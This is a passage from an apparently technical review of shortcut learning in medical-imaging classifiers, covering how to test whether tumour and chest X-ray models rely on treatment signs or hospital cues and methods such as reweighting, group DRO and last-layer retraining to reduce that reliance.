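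The broadest evidence on hospital cues in such models comes from pathology. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 foundation models with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 types of tissue or tumour from 34 medical centres. Centres cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which affects how the images look.

One of the benchmark's measures, the robustness index, is calculated from the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. It compares how many show the same type of tissue but come from another centre with how many show a different type but come from the same centre. If the second group is larger, the model's features reflect the centre more than the biology. The read-out tests described earlier do not compare these two influences.

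The centre affected all 20 models, though some much less than others. The researchers found that classifiers built on features strongly influenced by the centre could make serious diagnostic errors. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its features afterwards made such errors less likely but did not eliminate them. Pretraining therefore does not remove the problem that Zech and colleagues found in 2018, but the large differences between models suggest that the problem can be reduced.

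Foundation models can also confuse one disease with another, as the biomarker networks did. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds realistic signs of a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. Its developers gave the original and edited images to existing classifiers, including foundation models, and found that adding signs of one disease also raised the scores for others. A classifier that had learned each disease separately might be expected to change only the score for the added disease.

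Some of this increase may be reasonable. Fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can both make the lungs look whiter, so a radiologist who saw signs of one might also consider the other more likely. The editing program could also have added signs of a second disease by accident, because it learned from images in which diseases often occur together. This experiment is therefore more ambiguous than Winkler's, where the researchers changed only the ink on a real lesion.

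Few developers report the information that would reveal a general shift in scores like the one the ink caused. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, and only 10 provided evidence on whether the predicted probabilities were accurate or how uncertain they were.

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text, may also use the text of a question as a shortcut. Medical benchmarks often combine an image with a case history and a list of possible answers, and the text alone may be enough to choose the right one. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six leading models on six such benchmarks and found that the models often answered correctly without the image. On image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 answered about four fifths correctly with the image and about two thirds without it.

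The drop shows that the image helped GPT-5 on some questions. Answering without the image can also be reasonable, because a good doctor can often guess the diagnosis from a detailed history. Some of the quizzes may also have been in the model's training data. The result is mainly evidence about the benchmark, since a score of four fifths is weak evidence of how well a model reads images if it could earn most of that score from the text.

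*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a more troubling version of the same behaviour, in which leading models were asked about medical images they had not been given and often described them in detail, including signs of disease. Their accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told them there was no image and asked them to guess. The researchers also trained a model on only the text of a standard set of questions about chest X-rays. It ranked first on that benchmark without the images, ahead of models that had them.

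## Tests that reveal what a classifier relies on

A developer's data and tools determine how closely they can vary a treatment sign while keeping the disease the same. If the images are labelled for the sign, the developer can simply compare patients with and without it. With an outline of the organ or image-editing software, they can alter a single patient's image. When nobody suspects a particular cue, the available methods mostly produce hypotheses that still need one of these tests.

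### Comparing labelled groups

If someone has marked which test images show a treatment sign, the developer can sort the images into four groups, by whether they show a tumour and whether they show a treatment sign, and compare the classifier's average score in each group. The table shows these averages for three classifiers that could result from training on the tumour-scan collection.

| Kind of patient | Uses both signs | Uses only the treatment sign | Uses only the lesion sign |
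|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, treatment sign | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| Tumour, no treatment sign | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| No tumour, treatment sign | 89% | 98% | 22% |
| No tumour, no treatment sign | 6% | 9% | 22% |

Among patients with the same disease status, the treatment sign does not change the score from the classifier that uses only the lesion sign. It raises the scores from the other two, both in patients with a tumour and in those without. Olesen and colleagues found this pattern for chest drains.

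The comparison among tumour-free patients is more convincing than the one among patients with tumours. A treated tumour may score higher because it is larger, but a tumour-free patient has no tumour to explain a high score. Even so, the comparison shows only that scores differ between people with and without the sign, and something else may explain the difference. Tumour-free people with a stent may be sicker or come from another hospital, for example. Comparing patients with lesions of similar size, as the Munich pneumothorax researchers did, removes lesion size as an explanation but leaves others.

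A developer can also calculate one AUC for patients in whom the sign agrees with the diagnosis and another for those in whom the two conflict, as Kina and Petersen did for chest drains. A large gap is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the sign, but it doesn't show how much else the classifier has learned. In the tumour-scan example, this test gives the same result for the classifier that uses both signs and the one that uses only the treatment sign, and only the AUC among untreated patients distinguishes them.

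The main practical difficulty is that contradictory cases are rare in the datasets that cause the problem. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a pneumothorax dataset in which only 1% of images showed a drain without a pneumothorax. The test set had 16 such images. If a classifier raised a false alarm on eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 25% to 75%.

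### Removing the organ

Another test requires an outline of the organ but no prior guess about which cue the classifier uses. The tester blanks out the organ and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still separates patients with cancer from those without, it must be using something outside the organ.

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on CT scans for pancreatic cancer in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*. They took 82 scans of people with a normal pancreas from a US government collection and 82 randomly chosen scans of patients with pancreatic tumours or cysts from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. The collection a scan came from therefore revealed whether it was normal or abnormal. Other pancreatic cancer research has also paired these two collections in this way.

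The researchers prepared four versions of each scan: the original, one with every pixel of the pancreas, including any tumour, set to zero, one with only the pancreas, and one with only image noise, the fine grain that a scanner and its software leave in a picture. To make the noise version, they subtracted each slice from the next, which cancels most of the anatomy, then filtered out the remaining edges, averaged small uniform patches and enlarged the result. Nobody could recognise a body part in the noise images. The researchers then trained a separate system on each version and tested it on held-out scans.

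| Version used for training and testing | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan, with the pancreas | 0.95 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Pancreas removed | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Noise only | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Pancreas only | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.92 |

The system trained on the pancreas alone scored lowest, significantly below both the system trained on whole scans and the one trained on scans with the pancreas removed. If the systems had been recognising cancer, the pancreas alone should have been enough for a high score, and removing it should have lowered the score sharply.

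These four AUCs come from four systems, so the 0.97 shows that a system can separate the two collections without the pancreas, but doesn't by itself show that the system trained on original scans didn't use it. For a more direct comparison, Mahmood and colleagues also tested each system on the other versions of the scans. The system trained on original scans did about as well when they removed the pancreas, but much worse when they kept only the pancreas.

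Blanking out the pancreas can still leave signs of a tumour, because the hole has the shape of the organ, and a tumour can change that shape or distort the tissue nearby. The noise images contain neither shape nor anatomy, so the 0.98 is the stronger result. The most likely cause is differences in scanners and processing between the two collections, although larger patients also produce noisier scans. The 0.82 doesn't measure visible cancer alone, because the pixels of the pancreas carry the same noise as the rest of the scan.

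The researchers could not identify which difference mattered. The public files did not include the settings of the software that turns scanner readings into images, and the Decathlon's documentation gave a slice thickness of 2.5 mm, although the values in some files ranged from 0.7 to 7.5 mm. There was also little data, with only 17 test scans for each round of training.

All four systems did significantly worse on 116 patients from another set, scanned with a different type of CT. That result can't show whether they relied on stents, because the researchers had excluded patients with metal next to the pancreas.

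Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied the idea to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Blanking out the exact outline of the lungs leaves their shape visible, so they also made versions with a whole rectangle around the lungs blanked out. In detecting fluid around the lungs, classifiers trained and tested on the same version scored between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the rectangle blanked out.

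They also tested the classifier trained on full images, without retraining it, on the other versions. Its AUC for fluid was 0.86 with the lungs removed and 0.47 with only the lungs left. Shortcut learning may not explain all of this difference. When the researchers showed the classifier the whole rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline, its AUC rose to 0.91. Fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, where an outline drawn by a program may cut it off, so some of the fluid may have remained visible in the images "without lungs". A classifier may also fail on a mostly black image simply because it is unlike anything in the training set.

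A human reader can help check whether the remaining pixels contain medical evidence. A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 of the X-rays and identified two of the 35 findings in the images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are missing. This was only one reader, who also found some full images hard to interpret. Still, the resident missed almost all the findings while the classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, which suggests that the classifiers were using something other than ordinary signs of disease.

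A classifier can pass this test and still rely on the wrong feature. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc, 0.68 with the full image, and 0.58 or 0.44 without the disc, depending on the shape removed. These results are roughly what one would hope for, but when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only classifier rose to 1. The classifier was evidently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

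The same limitation applies to stents, because blanking out the pancreas often removes part of a biliary stent along with the tumour. The AUC would then fall whether the classifier had learned to recognise stents or tumours.

### Editing the image

Editing an image can change one feature and leave the rest alone, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. The tests that used photographs of moles with and without ink, and the swapped text markers on COVID-19 X-rays, were of this kind. Replacing a pneumothorax with a convincing image of lung is harder, and researchers now use image-generating networks to do it.

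Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. The model makes images by removing noise in small steps, guided by a text description. Their editing method needs two outlines. The program follows a written instruction, such as a description of a normal X-ray, inside one outline and restores the original content inside the other after every step. The rest of the image may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

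They used the method to supply the cases missing from the pneumothorax collection. They took X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and erased the pneumothorax while preserving the drain. This gave them more than 600 images to add to the 16 real ones that showed a drain without a pneumothorax. In a separate experiment, they erased signs of COVID-19 but kept the text markers and other features of the hospital. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers.

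| Classifier | Unedited test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on the biased collection | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on another collection to outline the air and the drain as well | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, positive and negative images from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

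None of the edited images should still show a pneumothorax, so an accuracy of 17.9% means the classifier still reported one in 82% of them.

One possible explanation is that the edits left some of the pneumothorax or an artefact that resembled it. The second and fourth classifiers are in the table to check for this. They mostly classified the same edited images correctly, which is good evidence that the edits worked, but it isn't conclusive because an artefact can mislead one network and not another. The 12-point drop for the second pneumothorax classifier could come from a remaining reliance on drains or from imperfect edits.

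The greatest risk is that an edit changes more than the tester intended. An image-generating model learns from the same kind of biased collections as the classifier, so it learns the same associations. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an earlier method guided by text but not by outlines, erasing the pneumothorax also erased the drain and reduced the contrast of the whole image. If the classifier's score fell after that edit, a tester who trusted the edit would conclude that the classifier had relied on the pneumothorax, when the missing drain might have caused the fall. Another earlier method, which chooses the area to edit automatically, often included the drain in that area.

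The researchers also measured such side effects by adding signs of fluid to healthy lungs and checking whether a program that outlines lungs still found them in the right place. The overlap between the program's outline and the correct one was 95.5% before editing, 93.9% after edits with their method and 80.1% after edits guided only by text.

Protective outlines work only if the cue and the disease occupy different parts of the image. A drain and a pneumothorax are usually separable, but a stent can run through a tumour. A surgical cavity is even harder to separate, since it lies where the tumour used to be. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that no generative method can fully guarantee that it makes no unwanted changes, and that the program they used to filter out bad edits may be biased too.

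To test for false alarms in treated patients, one can erase the lesion from a scan and keep the treatment sign. Erasing the sign and keeping the lesion instead tests whether the classifier would miss a lesion in an untreated patient. In the tumour-scan example, a treated patient with a visible lesion scores 99.7%. Erasing the lesion lowers the score only to 88%, while erasing the treatment sign lowers it to 46%.

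### Finding groups with many errors

Every test so far needs a suspect or an outline. Slice discovery, which Olesen and colleagues used to study the gap between men and women, needs neither. They divide it into four steps:

1. Take the list of features that the classifier computes for each image.
2. Compress the list, in their case to 128 numbers.
3. Group images with similar numbers, keeping diseased and disease-free patients apart.
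4. Rank the groups by the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label.

Someone then looks through the best and worst groups for a visible difference. This method pointed to chest drains and to a possible cue that the researchers had not known about. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, they noticed that the groups differed in how many images showed heart monitor cables, and they labelled 100 images from each group to check.

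| Patients | Cables in the worst group | Cables in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

We would expect this pattern if cables raised the score. That is still a hypothesis, because patients on a heart monitor are also sicker and more often lying down, and either could affect how their lungs look. Erasing the cables from the images would be one way to test it. The method saved labour because the researchers labelled 400 images instead of a whole collection, but it depended on a person seeing the cables.

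Groups formed from a classifier's features may also miss differences that are not represented in those features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without using the classifier. The AUC varied between these groups by up to nearly twice as much as between random groups of the same size and make-up. Sharpness and noise differ between machines, so this method could help to find scanner effects. However, it could simply pick out blurred images, which are harder for any classifier. It would probably miss a stent, which is too small a part of a scan to change the overall balance much.

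*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that hospitals often lack the records needed to divide patients into subgroups. Its method, CAPRA, trains programs to estimate attributes such as age, image quality or X-ray direction from the image itself. It corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of patients whose attributes are known, then groups new images by the estimates. On retinal photographs, its groups matched the recorded attribute most closely linked to errors in 83% of cases, compared with about 37% for two methods that had no named attributes. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did worse than both on this measure, at 70.5% against 72.2% and 84.2%, but better on some other measures.

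Although the paper's title refers to "hidden subgroup analysis", CAPRA can test only attributes that someone has chosen beforehand and labelled in some patients. None of the attributes in the experiments was a treatment sign, so CAPRA would not have found stents. A developer who already suspected stents could label a few hundred patients and use CAPRA to estimate the labels for the rest of an archive, which would reduce the manual labelling needed for the four-group comparison. Errors in the estimated labels could still hide part of the difference between groups, as with the drain labels in the MedCLIP study. Li and colleagues say that the estimates do not replace real records and that the method needs testing at more hospitals.

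### Attribution maps

Some methods make an attribution map by calculating how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and others cover one area at a time and record the effect. The maps are popular because they need no labels and anyone can look at them. They have helped researchers find real shortcuts, including the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. *Mask of truth* used them to show that a classifier for enlarged hearts responded to pacemakers as well as to the heart.

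Those cues were visible and easy to name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the person reading the map doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue to one class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

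The maps were helpful when the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it. On hand X-rays, maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps were much less useful for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Like a blur, the changes that radiotherapy leaves in a scan have no clear outline.

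A person who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. For such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a network that relied on the tag with maps from one that did not. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that a person would not have detected the problem from the maps. The numbers support this less strongly than they may seem to, because the researchers' scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three of the methods did differ. Still, an auditor usually has no second network for comparison, and a tag that is missing from the image can't appear on the map.

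The maps also gave false alarms. For a network that did not rely on the tag, the similarity to the ideal tag map was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A map that highlights a stent is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier depends on the stent, but does not prove that it does.

The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to say on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants knew there might be a shortcut. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew of possible shortcuts and used a different tool, concept activation. This tool measures how strongly a class depends on a feature that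 the tester names and illustrates with examples. Radiologists looking at familiar anatomy might do better than these participants.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is about which methods work and how to measure them. Researchers still need to confirm what a map suggests.

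*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test, OSCAR, to replace the inspection of single attribution maps. OSCAR requires three models: the classifier under test, a model trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex, and a baseline classifier trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are not linked. For each model, it divides the attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every image and takes each region's median rank across images. It then measures how far the rankings of the tested classifier and the attribute model agree beyond what the baseline can explain.

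In one experiment, researchers linked sex to fluid around the lungs in the training data, so that only 50 of 10,000 X-rays broke the link. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more X-rays that broke the link. Reading sex out of the features would have been a poor substitute for this test, because the AUC for the first type of network was 0.92 after training on the biased data and 0.91 after training on balanced data, even though the balanced version treated the groups much more equally.

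OSCAR needs a label for the attribute on every image and enough contradictory cases to train a fair baseline. Achara and colleagues say that it needs no annotation of the shortcut, but this is true only in that nobody has to outline it. A developer with those labels and cases could already expose the problem by comparing accuracy across four groups. In this experiment, the biased classifier was only 26% accurate on its worst group. OSCAR also provides a map of where the attribute's influence lies, which could be valuable when people can't see the cue.

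The medical experiments examined sex but not signs of treatment. The method also assumes that a given region shows the same anatomy in every image. This suits an infusion port better than a surgical cavity, which could be anywhere in the brain. Two models' maps can highlight the same region for different reasons, so agreement between them is still indirect evidence.

### Looking inside the network

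Some researchers look for shortcuts inside the network itself. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into small squares. Their network had 144 components called attention heads, each of which controls how much information it takes from each square. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head gave 35% of its attention to a single square containing the text. No other head gave more than 12% to any square.

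In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, this head attended more than twice as strongly to the corner as to the centre of the chest. The researchers then painted over the corner with realistic tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by half on average in that 62%, but barely changed in the other images. This is good evidence that the text in the corner draws the head's attention.

Switching the head off in a classifier trained for chest X-rays gave no clear evidence that the text affects diagnoses. It changed 5% of predictions, with no significant difference between images where the head attended to the corner (4.9%) and the rest (5.2%, p = 0.34). Switching off two more heads as well changed 10% of predictions, again with no significant difference between the two kinds of image (p = 0.53).

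Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret this as redundancy, meaning that removing a few heads doesn't remove the information about the text because it is also present elsewhere in the network. They conclude that tests of a classifier's output can miss a dangerous shortcut. That is possible, but their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the classifier hardly uses the text. The network in which they found the head had learned from everyday photographs, not diagnoses, so the head's response to high-contrast corners can't have begun as a medical shortcut. Painting over the text and checking whether the predicted disease changes would test this explanation more directly than switching off heads.

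As with read-out tests, finding a component that responds to a stent would help a developer decide where to look, but it would not show that the classifier relies on the stent.

### A test sequence for the tumour classifier

For the tumour classifier, the tests could run in this order, from the cheapest and most specific to the most open-ended.

1. **Label and compare.** Mark every stent, drain, clip, port and cavity in the test scans, including the tumour-free ones. Compare the average scores of the four groups, and calculate the AUC among untreated patients separately. If the contradictory groups are too small, look for tumour scans from before treatment and for people who had stents because of gallstones.
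2. **Match the patients.** Repeat the comparison among patients from the same hospital, with tumours of similar size.
3. **Remove the organ.** Blank out a rectangle around it and run the classifier without retraining. Then train a small separate model on noise images from the same scans. If that model succeeds, the tumour and tumour-free scans differ in how someone made them, whatever the main classifier has learned.
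4. **Edit the sign.** Erase ports, and any stents that lie clear of the tumour, and record the change in score. Make edits of the same size elsewhere in the scan as a control, and have a radiologist check that the tumour still looks the same. Leave out surgical cavities, which no edit can separate cleanly from the missing tumour.
5. **Search for other cues.** Run slice discovery on the scans, and use attribution maps to help interpret the groups with the most errors. Label any feature that turns up and go back to the first step with it.

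## Reducing reliance on treatment signs

The simplest way to keep a tumour classifier from learning treatment signs is to train it on scans taken before treatment. If too few are available, developers can give some scans more weight or change what they train the network to do. Most of these methods still need some scans of untreated tumours.

### Choosing the scans

To find scans from before treatment, developers need the dates of each scan and of the patient's first treatment, including any early stent. Using only these scans removes all signs of treatment, even faint radiation changes that nobody has labelled, so developers don't need to know which signs a network might learn.

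Using only scans taken before treatment makes the dataset smaller. Suppose the archive in the tumour-scan example holds an earlier scan for 40% of the 900 treated tumour patients. With the 100 untreated patients, that gives 460 tumour scans instead of 1,000. The treated patients with earlier scans may also differ from those without, since a hospital is more likely to have early scans of people it diagnosed itself than of people referred from elsewhere. The developers should also drop the 20 tumour-free scans that show a treatment sign. Otherwise only tumour-free scans would show one, and the classifier could learn that a stent is evidence against a tumour.

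Excluding treated patients is easier but leaves only 100 tumour scans. With either approach, the classifier is suitable only for untreated patients. Someone who arrives with a stent for gallstones would be unlike anyone in the training set, so their score could be too high or too low.

Matching keeps some treated patients. For each tumour patient, the developers look for a tumour-free patient with the same treatment history, and they discard anyone without a match. The collection contains only 20 tumour-free people with a treatment sign, so matching yields 20 treated pairs and 100 untreated pairs. To keep all 1,000 tumour scans, the developers would need another 880 treated people without a tumour. Some could be patients whose treatment had worked, like those in Bouget and colleagues' brain tumour data whose scans showed little or no tumour after surgery. The kind of treatment has to match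 too, because pairing tumour patients who have a stent with tumour-free patients who have an infusion port would let the classifier use either object to predict whether a patient has a tumour.

| Choice | Tumour scans | Tumour-free scans | Patients the classifier can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude treated patients | 100 | 980 | Untreated |
| Also use earlier scans of treated patients | 460 | 980 | Untreated |
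| Match within the collection | 120 | 120 | Both, but it learns from only 20 treated tumour patients |
| Match after adding 880 treated people without a tumour | 1,000 | 1,000 | Both, but it learns from only 100 untreated tumour patients |

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every scan but makes the rare kinds count more. Developers sort the training scans into the same four groups as when comparing scores, and multiply each scan's loss by a weight:

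weight = 1 ÷ share of the training scans that belong to the same group

| Group | Scans | Share | Weight | Scans × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, treatment sign | 900 | 45% | 2.22 | 2,000 |
| Tumour, no treatment sign | 100 | 5% | 20 | 2,000 |
| No tumour, treatment sign | 20 | 1% | 100 | 2,000 |
| No tumour, no treatment sign | 980 | 49% | 2.04 | 2,000 |

After weighting, half of the tumour scans and half of the tumour-free scans show a treatment sign. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50% ÷ 50% = 1 whether the sign is present or absent. Since the sign does not change the odds of a tumour, the best classifier on the weighted data does not use it. It gives a score of 89% to scans with a visible lesion and 14% to scans without one, the same as after Kina and Petersen's correction.

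This calculation assumes that tumours are equally visible in treated and untreated patients. If treatment had shrunk some tumours, so that only 60% of those in treated patients were visible, the treatment sign would still affect how to interpret the rest of the scan. In the weighted data, a patient without a visible lesion would have a 31% probability of a tumour if treated and 14% if untreated.

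Weighting can't add information that the scans lack. The 20 treated people without a tumour now count as much as the 980 untreated ones, so any peculiarity of those 20 has a large effect. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted scans would give an equally precise average:

effective number of scans = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For these weights, the result is about 258, although the collection has 2,000 scans. If only 5 of the 1,000 tumour patients were untreated, the result would be about 63, and each of those 5 scans would count 199 times as much as a treated tumour scan. A large network could memorise those 5 scans. Their loss would be nearly zero, so even a large weight would have little effect on training. Weighting cannot help if the collection has no untreated tumour scans.

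### Minimising the worst group's loss

The weights above are fixed before training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead adjusted them during training, according to the network's loss on each group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss on the worst group rather than the average loss.

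The tumour-scan example shows why this changes the result. A classifier that uses only the treatment sign has an average loss of 0.21, while one that uses only the lesion sign has 0.38, so ordinary training prefers the first. But the treatment-only classifier has a loss of 3.83 on its worst group, treated people without a tumour. The lesion-only classifier's loss is at most 0.39 in any group, so group DRO prefers it. Training proceeds as follows:

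1. Sort the training images into groups by label and cue, and give each group the same weight.
2. Run the network on some of the images and calculate the loss for their groups.
3. Increase the weights of groups with a high loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network, multiplying each image's loss by the weight of its group.
5. Repeat from step 2.

This adds less than 5% to training time, but on its own it may achieve nothing. A network that has memorised every training image has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. On the celebrity photographs described earlier, networks trained to that point were 41.1% accurate on blond men, with or without group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% without it. A strong penalty on large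 weights had a similar effect.

They also compared group DRO with reweighting, choosing each method's settings by its accuracy on the worst group of a validation set. The bird photographs in the table had artificial backgrounds. The sentence task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading cue was words such as "never".

| Task | Smallest group in training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
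|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting was nearly as good as group DRO on the images but failed on the sentences, apparently because it gave too much weight to one rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The bird result is encouraging for small datasets, since the smallest group had only 56 images. But a bird is much easier to see than an early tumour, and these networks were pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs.

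### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a treatment sign may still have learned to recognise tumours. In that case, only the last layer, which decides how much each feature counts, needs correcting. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed doing this in three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the images.
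2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the label are not linked.

In the tumour-scan example, retraining on a balanced set would reduce the treatment sign's contribution to the log odds from 6.09 to 0 and leave the lesion sign's at 3.93. Jabbour and colleagues also trained only the last layer, but they used a skewed set of images for that step and relied on the earlier layers to limit the effect of the skew.

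The method is quick, but the balanced set can be hard to assemble. The tumour-scan collection has only 20 treated people without a tumour, so a set with four equal groups could contain at most 80 scans. A network with 1,024 features could fit the labels of 80 scans in many ways, so the developers would have to restrict the new layer to keep it from fitting chance patterns.

Retraining the last layer also works only if the information about tumours reaches that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in several standard benchmarks. Neither method can help if the network never learned to recognise untreated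 tumours at any layer.

### Teaching the network where the lesion is

An outline of the lesion shows the network which part of the image the label refers to. The developers add a second output that marks the lesion pixel by pixel, and train both outputs together. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, used this loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (overlap loss + pixel loss)

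The overlap loss is high when the predicted outline covers the wrong area, and the pixel loss penalises each wrongly labelled pixel. The number λ sets how much the outline matters compared with the diagnosis. After this stage, the developers discard the outline output and keep the rest of the network.

This method requires someone to outline the lesions, but not to name the treatment signs. In the tumour-scan example, 150 of the tumour scans have no visible lesion to outline. Surgical cavities also make outlining harder, because an annotator must separate the cavity from any tumour that remains at its edge.

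The network can also learn to outline lesions well and still use a stent for the diagnosis, because the classification output can use the whole image. Outlines make lesion features easier to learn, but the stent remains just as informative. In Munich, the pneumothorax algorithm trained with the most outlines depended least on drains, but its training images also differed in other ways.

Bai and colleagues compared training on outlines with two other methods, one based on relationships between images and the other on matching images with text. All three directed more of the network's attention to lesions, and matching with text worked best. However, the texts were standard phrases for each diagnosis, so they did not give the location of an individual patient's lesion. A network that attends to the lesion may also still use other cues. Sourget and colleagues found that most of the image-and-text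 models they tested did better on pneumothorax when a drain was present.

Another approach restricts the image area given to the classifier. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) first located the lungs, then classified the image, including the small patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. Performance was similar on images with and without chest tubes. Restricting the area removes text markers at the edge of an image, but not a drain that crosses the lung or a stent that runs through the tumour.

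Pretrained models may also lack the detail needed to outline a lesion. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), foundation models were good at detecting pneumothorax in images with a chest tube but failed on images without one. Their outlines were poor in both cases. The best overlap with the correct outline, 48%, came from a network trained end-to-end on the task rather than a foundation model.

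### Separating the cue from the disease

Developers can also train a network to keep information about the cue apart from information about the disease. The network produces two short lists of numbers for each image and has to predict the disease from the first and the cue from the second. Training minimises:

loss = average loss of the two predictions + λ × dependence between the two lists

If the second term is small, the first list should contain little information about the cue. In their February 2026 benchmark, Müller and Berens compared three measures of dependence. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in one list are also far apart in the other. Mutual information measures how much information one list gives about the other, and a second network has to estimate it during training. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how the numbers in the two lists are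 distributed.

They also tested adversarial training, which uses a single list. One classifier learns to predict the cue from the list, while the rest of the network learns to predict the disease and make the cue prediction fail.

The benchmark also used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the cue. The original training collections had 100,014 chest X-rays, 59,756 retinal scans and 39,980 digits. The AUCs in the table are for the reversed test, after training on images in which the cue matched the label 95% of the time. Müller and Berens ran each method with and without rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups. The last two columns are for the chest X-rays. The first of these shows how often a simple classifier could guess the patient's sex from the list used for the disease, where 50% is chance.

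| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, retinal scans | Sex guessed correctly | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
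| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Müller and Berens rank mutual information and rebalanced distance correlation highest, and prefer rebalanced distance correlation because it is much faster. On the digits, it took 3 minutes, compared with 501 minutes for mutual information without rebalancing.

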